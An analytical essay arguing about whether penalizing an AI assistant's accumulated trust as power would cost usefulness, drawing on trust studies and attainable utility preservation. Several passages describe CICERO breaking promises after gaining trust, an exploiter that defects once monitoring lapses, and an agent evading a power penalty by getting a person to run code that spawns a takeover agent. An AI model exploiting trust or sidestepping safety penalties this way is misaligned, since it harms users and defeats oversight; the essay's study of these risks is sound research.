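# Penalizing an AI assistant's accumulated trust: the cost to usefulness and the narrower alternatives

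## The argument and its terms

Some proposals for safe AI subtract a penalty from a system's objective whenever the system gains power, meaning the ability to bring about outcomes. The natural targets are systems that might take control of money, computers or weapons. AI assistants, the chat systems that people use for advice and office work, are a harder case because an assistant gains people's trust, which is a kind of power, simply by being good at its job. One objection to power penalties is therefore that they would severely limit the usefulness of assistants.

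A hypothetical case illustrates the objection. The owner of a small firm starts asking an assistant about tax. For a few months she checks each answer against the official guidance or with her accountant, and the answers are good. Then she lets the assistant draft the firm's returns, but reads every line before filing. After a year of good advice, she files the drafts without reading them.

A safety researcher might count the owner's trust as power, because the assistant could now get a false return filed. A year ago the owner would have read the false draft first, and today it would go straight to the tax authority. The assistant may be no more capable than it was, but the owner checks less. The owner sees a product that works. She wanted her evenings back, and reading every line would take them away again. Both are right about the facts, and the trouble is that the researcher's concern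 and the owner's benefit come from the same reduction in checking.

The researcher's worry has some precedent. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) examines game transcripts of CICERO, a system Meta built to play the alliance-making board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England it would defend them if anyone invaded. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany the attack could begin. Meta had tried to train it to be honest. *Diplomacy* rewards betrayal, so this is weak evidence about what a tax assistant would do, but it shows that an AI system can win someone's trust and then exploit it. The paper also describes a slower process that looks more like the tax case, in which an assistant's flattery lulls users into giving it more and more authority.

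### Terms

Everyday speech runs several of the relevant ideas together, and the argument depends on keeping them apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the tax case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the assistant's output is right, or does what the person needs, on a given kind of task | The share of draft returns that are correct |
| Trust | A person's readiness to act on the output without checking it | The owner's readiness to file unread |
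| Reliance | Actually acting on the output | Filing the draft |
| Accumulated trust | Trust built up over past use and available to the assistant in later exchanges | What a year of good drafts has left behind |
| Checking cost | What it costs a person to verify one output before acting on it | An evening with the guidance, or an accountant's fee |
| Attainable utility | How well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present situation if it tried | How well the assistant would do at getting a false return filed, if it tried |
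| Power penalty | A term subtracted from an AI's objective when it becomes more able to bring about outcomes | A charge for that new ability |
| Alignment tax | The usefulness or performance given up to make a system safer | Whatever help the owner loses because of the charge |

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, similarly ties trust to a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance to whether people act on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. An owner who reads every line of a return the assistant drafted before filing it is relying on the assistant with little trust. An owner who would file the draft unread, but has no return due this month, trusts the assistant without relying on it. A penalty on power mostly concerns trust, because what an assistant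 *could* get someone to do depends on what that person would accept unchecked, even if the occasion has not come up yet. Trust also differs from reliability, which is a property of the assistant, and either can change without the other.

The idea behind the phrase "alignment tax" came first from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), he argued that aligning an advanced AI takes longer because it needs extra code and testing, and because the developers cannot always do things the fastest way. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 speech by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on alignment, and notes that he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* gives the same history and credits Christiano with making the term popular.

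Within a few years AI companies were measuring the tax. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested Anthropic's language models with and without a long prompt of sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python coding, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models, which counts as a tax, but raised the scores of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, explained that the size of the tax matters because developers might not adopt a technique that reduces performance too much. Researchers still use the term for losses on benchmarks. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), for instance, a strong alignment setting lowered the score of a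 Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 82% to 66% on a set of school mathematics problems, and raised its score on a test of truthfulness by about five points.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates the performance lost to alignment from the added development effort and the delay. There is a performance tax on a capability if the unaligned model performs at level *Z* and the aligned one at a lower level *Z′*. Leike suggests measuring the tax by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to get back to *Z*. If it has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He thinks even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch.

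The argument about trust concerns a performance tax that benchmarks would probably miss. A penalized assistant might know tax law as well as ever and score as well on a tax exam, but it would do less of its owner's work. One of Leike's own examples is closer to this kind of loss than any benchmark is. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety limits that made some legitimate uses harder, which he counts as a performance tax. Competitors with fewer limits saw wider adoption, although he notes that they differed in other ways too.

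### Why penalize power at all

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list "power aversion" among the research directions that might reduce catastrophic risk from AI. They mean giving models an incentive to avoid power, or to avoid gaining more of it than necessary. They argue that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI that plans strategically has a reason to acquire it whatever its task, and people have a reason to build AIs that seek power because such systems are more useful. If such a system's goals turned out to be wrong, it could permanently disempower humanity. One remedy they sketch is to use models that can assess power to penalize a system that seeks it. They also suggest that other models could predict, before an agent starts a task, what types of power the task requires and how much.

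Hendrycks and Mazeika were not writing specifically about chat assistants. But for the types of power, they cite a 1959 essay by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, whose list includes expert power, the influence people have because others believe they are knowledgeable. The tax assistant has this kind of power, so it would be hard to argue that the proposal excludes trust.

Their wording could also mean two rather different proposals. One is to penalize all power. The other is to penalize only power beyond what the task needs, in the spirit of a computer security rule that Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend, under which an agent gets only the permissions and power its job requires. For the tax assistant, a penalty on all power would apply to all of the owner's trust, whereas a penalty on excess power first requires deciding how much trust a tax assistant should have. The argument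 below is against penalizing all power.

### The argument

It has four premises.

1. Much of an assistant's value comes from people acting on its output without redoing the work.
2. People who see the assistant succeed check it less, so usefulness builds trust.
3. Trust enlarges what the AI could get people to do, so a power penalty counts it.
4. The assistant can lower that charge only by being less useful, less reliable or less used.

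The conclusion is that a power penalty imposes a large alignment tax on assistants. If an assistant loses points when its owner trusts it, it scores better when its drafts are worse, when it adds so many warnings that she goes back to reading the drafts, or when she stops using it. Each of these outcomes leaves her worse off, even though the assistant has done nothing wrong.

No canonical text appears to state the whole argument. Its parts come from debates over impact penalties (penalties for the changes an AI makes to the world or to its own abilities), human factors research (the study of how people work with machines), and some recent formal work on advice.

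The formal work is the closest match. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can do nothing except talk to a person. In each round *t*, some fraction of the person's behaviour follows the advice. He writes this fraction as ε*ₜ*, and it corresponds to reliance in the sense above. It changes from round to round according to

ε*ₜ₊₁* = (1 − δ) ε*ₜ* + η(*mₜ*) (1 − ε*ₜ*).

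Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η(*mₜ*) is how strongly the message in that round builds it up. The factor (1 − ε*ₜ*) is the room left to grow, so reliance rises more slowly as it nears its ceiling. Oberman shows that the adviser can shift a person's next step away from what they would otherwise have done by a maximum amount that grows in proportion to ε. This is a mathematical form of premise 3, which says that an AI with access only to a conversation gains power as people follow it more. He illustrates the model with driving directions, an example that follows the same pattern as the tax case. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can no longer work out the route alone.

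His model also shows where the argument could fail. To work out when an adviser would set out to build reliance, Oberman gives it a choice between a maximally helpful answer, for which η is zero, and a slightly less useful message that fosters dependence. If real assistants were like that, a penalty on growing reliance would not make them less useful, because it would discourage only the less useful messages. The argument that the penalty would greatly reduce usefulness requires helpful answers to build reliance by themselves, so η must be above zero for a plain, correct draft of a tax return. The driving example suggests that it is, and so does common sense, but this is an empirical claim and the simplified model assumes the opposite. Oberman does concede, in the argument's favour, that a cap on an AI's influence limits the helpful influence along with the harmful.

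The limited evidence on premise 2, that success leads people to check less, is mixed. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth tested how far people would follow it. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful models 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. That fits the premise, since a better record went with more trust. But trust in the helpful models did not grow. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw errors.

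If people arrive trusting, the argument needs only a small change. Good work keeps trust from falling instead of building it up, and an assistant penalized for trust still gains by making mistakes that its users can see. A second result is harder to reconcile with the argument. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, people no longer told good models from bad ones, and a model that had been wrong every time still persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for one that had always been right. Tax work is closer to this condition than to the one where people saw the answers, because nobody writes to the owner to confirm that her return was correct. Some of the trust that a penalty would target may therefore have little to do with usefulness, and discouraging that part would do her much less harm.

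The argument depends most on premise 4, which is probably also its weakest premise because of the word "only". If an assistant put the relevant rule next to each figure in the return, checking would be easy, and the owner might keep doing it without losing much. The word "large" in the conclusion also depends on how heavy the penalty is, since an assistant might accept a light one and behave as before.

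### Three narrower penalties

The *Alignment Tax* reference page on LessWrong, an AI safety forum, credits Christiano with two ways of dealing with such a tax. Developers can accept it, or researchers can try to reduce it. Three narrower versions of the power penalty are attempts to reduce it.

- A penalty on the misuse of trust charges the assistant when it uses a person's readiness to act unchecked to get them to do what honest advice would not have led them to do.
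- A penalty on the trust gap, which is trust minus reliability, charges it when people trust it more than its record warrants.
- A penalty on harmful dependence charges it only for dependence that people would reject or could not undo.

For the firm's owner, these penalties would work very differently. Under a penalty on misuse, the assistant could draft correct returns for another ten years without being penalized. A penalty on the trust gap would apply if she filed the drafts unread while one in five was wrong, even if every mistake was an honest one. A penalty on harmful dependence would depend on whether she is content to have handed the work over, and whether she could still do the return herself, or find an accountant who would, if the assistant disappeared in March.

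## Why useful help leads people to stop checking

The argument assumes that much of an assistant's value comes from people acting on its output without redoing the work, and that people check the output less as they see the assistant succeed. Both assumptions fit the case of the firm's owner and her tax returns. Neither holds everywhere, because people can also benefit from help that they check, and they can trust an assistant that has done nothing to earn their trust.

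### Influence in one exchange

Decision theorists measure the value of a piece of information by how much better a person expects to do with it than without it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer wrote in 1971 that "Information is of value only if it can affect action", and De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove a precise version of the claim. In slightly simplified notation,

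value of information = E[*v*(*q*)] − *v*(*p*).

Here *p* is what the person believes before the information arrives, and *q* is what she believes afterwards. The function *v* gives the best payoff she can expect from acting on a given belief, and E is the average over everything she might learn. The value is never negative, and it is zero exactly when some action that was best beforehand remains best whatever she learns.

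Their example has two possible states of the world. One option yields 3 in the first state and nothing in the second, another yields 2 in either state, and a third yields nothing in the first state and 2.5 in the second. Someone who thinks the states equally likely should take the safe 2, because the other options yield 1.5 and 1.25 on average. If she gets a report that will move her probability for the second state to either 40% or 60%, the safe option is still best in both cases, so the report is worth nothing to her even though it is real evidence. A report that settled the question would let her get 3 or 2.5, an average of 2.75, so it would be worth 0.75 more than the safe option alone.

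The same holds for tax advice. The assistant's advice is useful as advice only if it could change the return the owner files, so a penalty that eliminated the assistant's influence on her would also eliminate that usefulness.

This calculation leaves out the work an assistant saves. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) gives the example of a person who wants to learn a secret number and can find out the first 20 digits of a combination. Those digits are worth nothing by the usual calculation, because they do not change the probability of any value the number might have. People still pay for such help because it saves them computation. Much of the owner's benefit is also saved work. She could have worked out the same return from her own books, but that would have taken up her evenings.

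The result about information also requires less than premise 1 does. To be valuable, advice must be able to influence the owner in the current exchange, but she need not carry any trust over to the next one. Suppose the assistant points out a deduction she has missed. She looks up the rule, finds that it applies and claims the deduction. The advice saves her money, though she takes nothing on trust. In principle she could consult the assistant for years and check every suggestion as if it came from a stranger. She would still benefit from its ideas, but she would have to check each one.

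### What trust saves over many exchanges

How much that checking adds up to depends mainly on its cost. The following numbers are an illustration, with no data behind them.

The owner gives the assistant 100 tasks of the same kind. A right answer is worth 10 to her. A wrong answer is worth −20 if she acts on it unchecked and 0 if she checks it. Each check subtracts *c* from her total and always reveals whether the answer is right.

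Let *r* be her estimate of the chance that the next answer is right. Her expected value is 10*r* − 20(1 − *r*) if she acts without checking and 10*r* − *c* if she checks. Checking avoids an expected loss of 20(1 − *r*), so it is worthwhile only while that loss exceeds *c*, which means while *r* is below 1 − *c*/20.

She starts with a uniform prior, meaning she considers every level of reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely. After she has checked *n* answers and found them all right, her estimate of the assistant's reliability is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is one half before she has checked any answers, two thirds after one, and ten elevenths after nine. The assistant is always right, but she does not know this.

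If each check subtracts 1 from her total, she should check until her estimate reaches 95%, which happens after 18 tasks (19/20). She acts on the other 82 answers without checking them and finishes with 1,000 − 18 = 982. If she had checked everything, she would have finished with 900. If each check subtracted 4, she could stop once her estimate reached 80%, which takes three right answers.

| Checking cost | Estimate at which checking stops paying | Tasks she checks | Total if she then stops | Total if she always checks | Share lost by always checking |
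|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 18 | 982 | 900 | 8% |
| 2 | 90% | 8 | 984 | 800 | 19% |
| 4 | 80% | 3 | 988 | 600 | 39% |

The more effort checking takes, the more the owner loses by withholding trust. This is the best argument for premise 1, because people tend to want help most with work that they would find slow or difficult to verify. But the table also implies that when checking takes a lot of effort, the owner stops after very few tasks. Three good answers, for example, would be only weak evidence about the fourth. Her trust is therefore most valuable to her where it rests on the least evidence.

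The example favours the argument by making the assistant perfect. Suppose instead it is right 90% of the time. With a checking cost of 1, the owner would earn 800 over 100 tasks by checking everything and 700 by checking nothing, so she ought to keep checking. With a checking cost of 4, she would earn 500 by checking everything and 700 by checking nothing. Whether she should file the same assistant's work unread therefore depends on the cost of checking. If a check cost more than 5, the example would no longer make sense, because she would expect to lose on the first task even with checking and might never start.

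*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study a similar rule of thumb, treating trust as reduced monitoring. In the model, two players meet repeatedly and each can cooperate or defect, but a player gives up some of its payoff to check what the other did. A trusting player checks every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by a set margin. After that, the player checks only occasionally, and goes back to checking every round if a check reveals a defection. When checking takes away a lot of the payoff and the temptation to defect is large, populations cooperate more if this strategy is available. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) analysed an earlier version of the model and found that trusting strategies did best when the interaction lasted many rounds and was of intermediate importance.

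The tax owner would keep most of the benefit of trust if she still made occasional checks. If she checked one answer in ten after she stopped checking every one, her total would average about 974 instead of 982 when each check subtracts 1 from it, and about 949 instead of 988 when each check subtracts 4.

But Perret and colleagues also include a player who exploits the rule by cooperating until the partner stops checking regularly, then defecting every time. If the partner checks one round in ten and the game lasts long enough, this player can expect to defect about ten times before being caught. The safety researcher worries that the tax assistant could do the same, and spot checks would limit the damage but not prevent it.

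### Help that needs little trust

Premise 1 covers much of an assistant's value, but there are exceptions, such as work that a machine can easily check. If a check cost 0.1 in the example, the owner would need 198 right answers before checking stopped being worthwhile. She would therefore check all 100 tasks, and she would lose nothing by withholding trust.

Formal proofs come close to this. When an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small checking program can verify every step. A mathematician can then accept the proof without trusting the AI, as long as she checks that the theorem it proves is the one she wanted. Software tests offer weaker protection because they cover only the cases someone thought to test, but they still let a programmer reject a lot of bad code without reading it.

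This exception has limits with coding agents, which write software and also run commands on the programmer's computer. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking at it closely. Running a command can delete data and reading a file can expose a password, and tests on the finished code would miss either one if it left no trace there. The survey relied on developers' own accounts and its sample was not representative, but it suggests that people can have easy ways to check a product and still place a good deal of trust in how the agent made it. Checking code doesn't always take little time, either. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which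 users of the coding assistant Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

One-off use is another exception. A traveller who asks an assistant to translate a single letter, and never uses it again, has no later occasion to act on any trust she gained. She may well act on the translation without checking it, but because of what she already thought of such systems. If a penalty stopped her from trusting the assistant more afterwards, she would lose nothing.

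Teaching can also be valuable without lasting trust. The assistant might explain the tax return line by line until the owner could complete it herself. She would depend on the explanations while she was learning, though she could test some of them by working through last year's return. Afterwards she would need the assistant less, and she would avoid the loss of skill that can come from handing a task over entirely. A penalty on accumulated trust would do little harm to this kind of help and might encourage it.

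A large share of ordinary use probably falls outside these exceptions. Jones and colleagues cite research in which most ChatGPT messages asked for information or practical guidance, and they point out that people usually consult language models about things they don't already know. Some of that guidance is teaching, but much of the rest is advice that the user would find slow to verify, and premise 1 holds for that advice.

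### How trust responds to success and failure

The owner in the example begins with an open mind and trusts the assistant only after checking its work. The four experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people often skip the checking.

The first four conversations established the advisor's track record, and the fifth tested whether participants would follow its advice over their own answer. The language models had instructions to argue for an assigned answer, true or false, as persuasively as they could. On the fifth question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. In the first two experiments, that question was one the participant felt unsure about. The third experiment used the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. The third experiment also randomly assigned whether participants learned the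 correct answer after each conversation.

The table gives the share of participants who switched to the model's answer on the fifth question.

| Participants | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, told the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, not told | 38% | 48% |

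The model's record made a detectable difference only among people who learned the correct answers, and it did so whether they were unsure or confident. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so it does not show that people preferred the worse advisor. Still, it is striking that 48% of these people abandoned a correct answer they had been sure of to follow a model that had been wrong four times in a row.

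In the fourth experiment, in which everyone learned the correct answers, Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisors. In the first conversation, before either had a record, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the humans persuaded 50%. After four right answers the model persuaded 90%, which the planned test could not distinguish from no change. That test was not quite fair, because the model had argued for true answers more often at the start than at the end. When the researchers matched the two stages in an exploratory analysis, the model's success rate rose from 74% to 90%. A good record may therefore build some trust, though there is not much room for it to grow. A model that had been right only half the time persuaded 55% at the end.

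Premise 2 is about checking, but these experiments measured how readily people adopted advice that they could test only by arguing with it, because participants were not supposed to look anything up. They also earned nothing for being right and had all five conversations in one session. Someone who uses an assistant for months, with her own money at stake, might learn more about its quality.

Two other studies fit the same pattern. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed 302 people as they wrote with a language model. Their trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale, mainly among those who started with low trust, while those who started with high trust stayed at about the same level. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how their trust changed after they encountered hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model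 presents as fact. About half (49%) reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

So people can trust an assistant that isn't useful, which weakens premise 2 if it means that an assistant has to earn trust through good work. But the argument against power penalties needs only the more modest claim that usefulness sustains trust, and the experiments do not contradict that claim. Correcting misplaced trust is also a different problem from limiting the trust that good work supports.

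### Whether experienced users check less

Even sustained trust might not reduce checking. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can quickly compare a claim with another source, ask for a new answer or request an explanation. People may therefore check routinely, however much they trust the system. In the example, checking always remains worthwhile if it takes little enough effort. If most people behave this way, we should expect experienced users to check about as much as new ones.

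The best field evidence comes from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub. Reviewers could approve a change, comment on it or ask for corrections. Over seven months of 2025, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. When all the reviews were pooled and sorted by the reviewer's experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

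Reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by humans fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' later changes were also no smaller than their earlier ones, so they were not easier to approve for that reason.

Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the pattern, meaning that reviewers inspected less after many good experiences. They stress that they cannot prove this, because they had no direct measure of code quality and all four main agents received updates during the year. The drop in comments does not prove it either. Reviewers comment largely when they find something to fix, so better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The researchers attribute this to longer queues, but nobody timed how long reviewers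 spent reading. Even on the most charitable interpretation, reviewers let more through as the agents improved, which is roughly what premise 2 predicts.

Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also suggest that experienced users check individual actions less, though they still supervise the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and people give it more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic, in an account reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets this gradual shift as a steady accumulation of trust. It adds that the product asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may be adjusting it because they prefer more independence. Wu and colleagues note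 that experienced users in these data also interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

In their own survey, Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities such as writing and testing code. If developers were mainly responding to how reliable an agent is at each kind of task, the activity would probably matter more.

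Field evidence is much scarcer for the kind of advice the tax owner gets, partly because conversation logs are a poor source of it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinize answers in real conversations, explains that logs show what people say next but mostly don't show their private beliefs or later decisions. A log might show that the owner asked for a return and thanked the assistant, but not whether she read the return before filing it. The claim that people like her check less over time therefore rests mostly on the effort that checking takes and on the comparison with programmers.

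## How a penalty on power counts trust

According to Premise 3, a power penalty counts trust because trust enlarges what an AI could get people to do. Whether a penalty does count trust depends on how it measures power. The most developed proposal is attainable utility preservation (AUP). *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the formula and tests it in small simulated worlds.

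### What the formula measures

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about. A factory robot rewarded for fetching parts might wreck an expensive machine on the way, and correcting the reward afterwards would not repair the machine. Turner and colleagues reasoned that accidents like this make many goals harder to achieve. If an agent keeps its ability to pursue a range of other goals, it will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it which goal that is.

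In a situation *s*, the agent scores each possible action *a* as follows:

score(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

scale(*s*) = Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

*R* is the reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designers also supply some auxiliary goals, and *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the agent's attainable utility for goal *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s*. The penalty adds up how much the action changes the agent's abilities compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the scale measures that change relative to what the agent could already do. The designers choose λ, which sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task.

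The auxiliary goals don't have to be meaningful. In the experiments, agents moved around small grids and had randomly generated auxiliary goals. One grid had a crate that the agent could push irreversibly into a corner, or avoid by taking a slightly longer route. Five random goals were enough to make the agent careful. In 2021, Turner told the AI safety podcast AXRP that follow-up work in larger environments had needed only one.

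The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because a robot that hides from its operators can do more than one they have switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would leave it free to hide. This choice matters a lot for an assistant, since trust mostly adds to what it can do. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked why the formula measures the robot's abilities when people mainly object to losing their own. Turner agreed that convenience was a large part of the reason, because a human's options are hard to specify. The two measures can give different results for trust. The tax owner's trust lets the assistant do more, but she may still be able to do as much as before.

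### Ten good answers

Suppose one auxiliary goal is "the user buys X". At first, the user would follow a recommendation to buy X 10% of the time. After the assistant gives her good answers to ten questions about other things, she would follow it 60% of the time. If the answers contribute equally, each raises the attainable utility for this goal by 0.05, and the assistant is penalized for each one. The penalty applies even if the assistant never mentions X, because it depends on what the assistant could do.

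| Good answer | Readiness to buy X before | Readiness to buy X after | Gain | Gain divided by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5th | 30% | 35% | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 10th | 55% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| All ten | 10% | 60% | 0.50 | 2.02 |

Premise 3 is true in this example, but the penalty for each answer, which is λ times the last column, falls as trust accumulates. The penalty for the tenth answer is less than a fifth of the penalty for the first, although the users a safety researcher would worry about are those who already trust the assistant.

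The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step, a rule that Turner and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline. An alternative is to compare the present with a world in which the agent had never acted. Under that alternative, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then throw the vase away, to return the world to how it would have been without its help. An assistant might similarly give good advice and then make a deliberate mistake so that the user trusts it less. The stepwise rule removes this incentive because it penalizes the assistant once for each gain in trust and would penalize it again for the mistake.

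The same rule leaves out trust that the assistant did not have to earn. When people start out trusting, as many did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an assistant has a lot of influence and is barely penalized for it.

Filan raised another problem, using an example from Victoria Krakovna, who also works on side effects. A robot opens a door on its way out of a house, and the wind will now wreck the room unless the robot closes the door again. Because the room would be wrecked if the robot did nothing, the penalty discourages it from closing the door. An assistant that notices a mistake in last week's tax draft would face a similar problem. If it says nothing, the owner files the draft and goes on trusting it. If it admits the mistake and her readiness to follow its advice falls from 60% to 50%, the penalty counts that drop. Turner had no clean way to distinguish a process such as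 the wind from a person's reaction, which the stepwise rule is supposed to allow for.

The figure of 0.05 also depends on the assumption that the assistant would recommend X in the very next exchange. Attainable utility normally covers a longer period. An assistant that was trying to sell X could give the ten good answers first and then recommend it, so its attainable utility is close to 0.60 before it has answered anything. Each good answer only brings the sale one exchange closer. In most of the experiments, a reward lost 0.4% of its value with each step of delay. At that rate, if her readiness never exceeds 60%, a good answer adds about 0.002 to attainable utility, less than a twentieth of 0.05.

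Turner and colleagues found this weakness in a case with an off-switch. If an agent can disable the switch now or a moment later, comparing one step of action with one step of inaction gives disabling it now almost no penalty. They suggest comparing, over a longer period, an agent that acts once and then idles with one that idles throughout. This works for the switch because the agent that idles throughout gets shut down. It helps less with trust because an assistant that has been idle can usually start earning trust later.

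Designers could bring the penalty back towards 0.05 by discounting the future heavily. In the grids, however, heavy discounting penalized ordinary movement, because the agent's measured abilities then depended on its immediate surroundings. An assistant might likewise be penalized for small, passing shifts in what a user is about to do. Premise 3 is therefore true of AUP in principle, but the size of the penalty for a good answer depends on how heavily the designers discount the future.

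### Charging for trust gained but not for trust spent

In 2020 Turner proposed a series of changes to the formula, mainly to stop very capable agents from getting around it.

| Change | Turner's reason | Consequence for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, and drop the auxiliary goals | An agent might become far better at its own goal while its measured abilities stayed the same | The penalty counts any trust that helps the assistant with its own task |
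| Leave out the reward that the action earns immediately | The agent was paying for doing its task | A good answer costs something only if it leaves the assistant better placed afterwards |
| Divide by what the agent would lose by idling for one step | The old scale shrank the penalty as the agent grew more powerful | Further trust no longer becomes cheap just because the assistant already has a lot |
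| Charge only for increases | Cautious behaviour often makes an agent less able to achieve its own goal | Losing trust costs nothing |

With all four changes, the penalty becomes

λ × max(*F*(*a*) − *F*(∅), 0) / (*V* − *Q*(∅)).

*F*(*a*) is how well the agent can expect to do at its own goal after the action, excluding the action's immediate reward. *V* is the best it can do from its present situation, and *Q*(∅) is the best it can do if it idles for one step first. For the best available action, the fraction is roughly the share of that action's advantage over idling that comes later. Suppose a tax answer gives the assistant 1 point now and adds trust that gives it another 0.05 in each of 20 later exchanges. Half of the advantage comes later, so the penalty is half of λ. If a traveller asks for a single translation and never comes back, the penalty is zero.

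Oddly, the last change removes the penalty for betraying a user's trust but keeps the penalty for earning it. Suppose the assistant earns a point whenever the user follows a recommendation, and she would now do so 60% of the time. It persuades her to buy a worthless product. She finds out, and the chance that she follows its next recommendation drops to 10%. The 2019 formula would penalize the assistant for the 0.50 drop in its ability to sell her anything else. The revised formula doesn't, because the sale was an immediate reward and the assistant's future ability went down, so only the loss of her future business would deter it. Yet the revised formula did penalize each of the ten honest answers that made the sale possible.

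Turner did this because he didn't want to penalize an agent for using up an opportunity that comes only once, such as finishing a level in a game. But a person's trust can be such an opportunity too. He also acknowledged a point from Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, that ignoring immediate reward is safe only if it is safe for the agent to chase its reward one step at a time. An assistant that earns points from sales doesn't meet that condition. Turner was trying to prevent catastrophes in which an AI accumulates power over people, and an agent that never accumulated trust would have little to abuse. As a safeguard for users, though, the revised penalty mostly targets the wrong behaviour.

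Turner seems to have seen that ordinary usefulness would count as power. When he explained the new scale, he wrote that an agent could go from 0.5 to 0.9 attainable utility "by just being more useful to your designers" and taking basic security precautions. He thought going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people, and he considered the first gain much less serious. Yet a formula that subtracts one value from the other gives 0.40 for the first gain and 0.09 for the second. The new scale keeps the penalty from shrinking near the top of the range, but it still penalizes gains that come from being useful.

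### Trust for one purpose

Michael Cohen, whose own safety proposal appears in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), questioned Turner about trust in an online discussion of an early version of AUP. He agreed that AUP would discourage an agent from winning a person over completely, because someone who would do anything it suggested could help it with almost any goal. But he thought the agent could get around this by giving the person a particular piece of code and persuading them to run it. Because the person would be willing to run only that code, the agent would become no better at pursuing other goals, and the penalty would stay low however much damage the code did.

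Turner asked why trust gained this way wouldn't also be useful for other goals. He added that even if it weren't useful for them, an agent that had taken over the world would have a much more secure existence, which should show up in its other abilities. Cohen answered that the code could create a second agent, which would take over and could keep the first agent's measured abilities near their old levels. He also conceded that trust doesn't usually work like this, and said that "presenting an argument to run this particular code" might describe the strategy better.

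Turner's other answer was a separate safeguard called intent verification. It penalizes any action that does not make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Cohen wanted to set it aside because he thought it would make an AI safe by itself, and he was asking what AUP could do without it.

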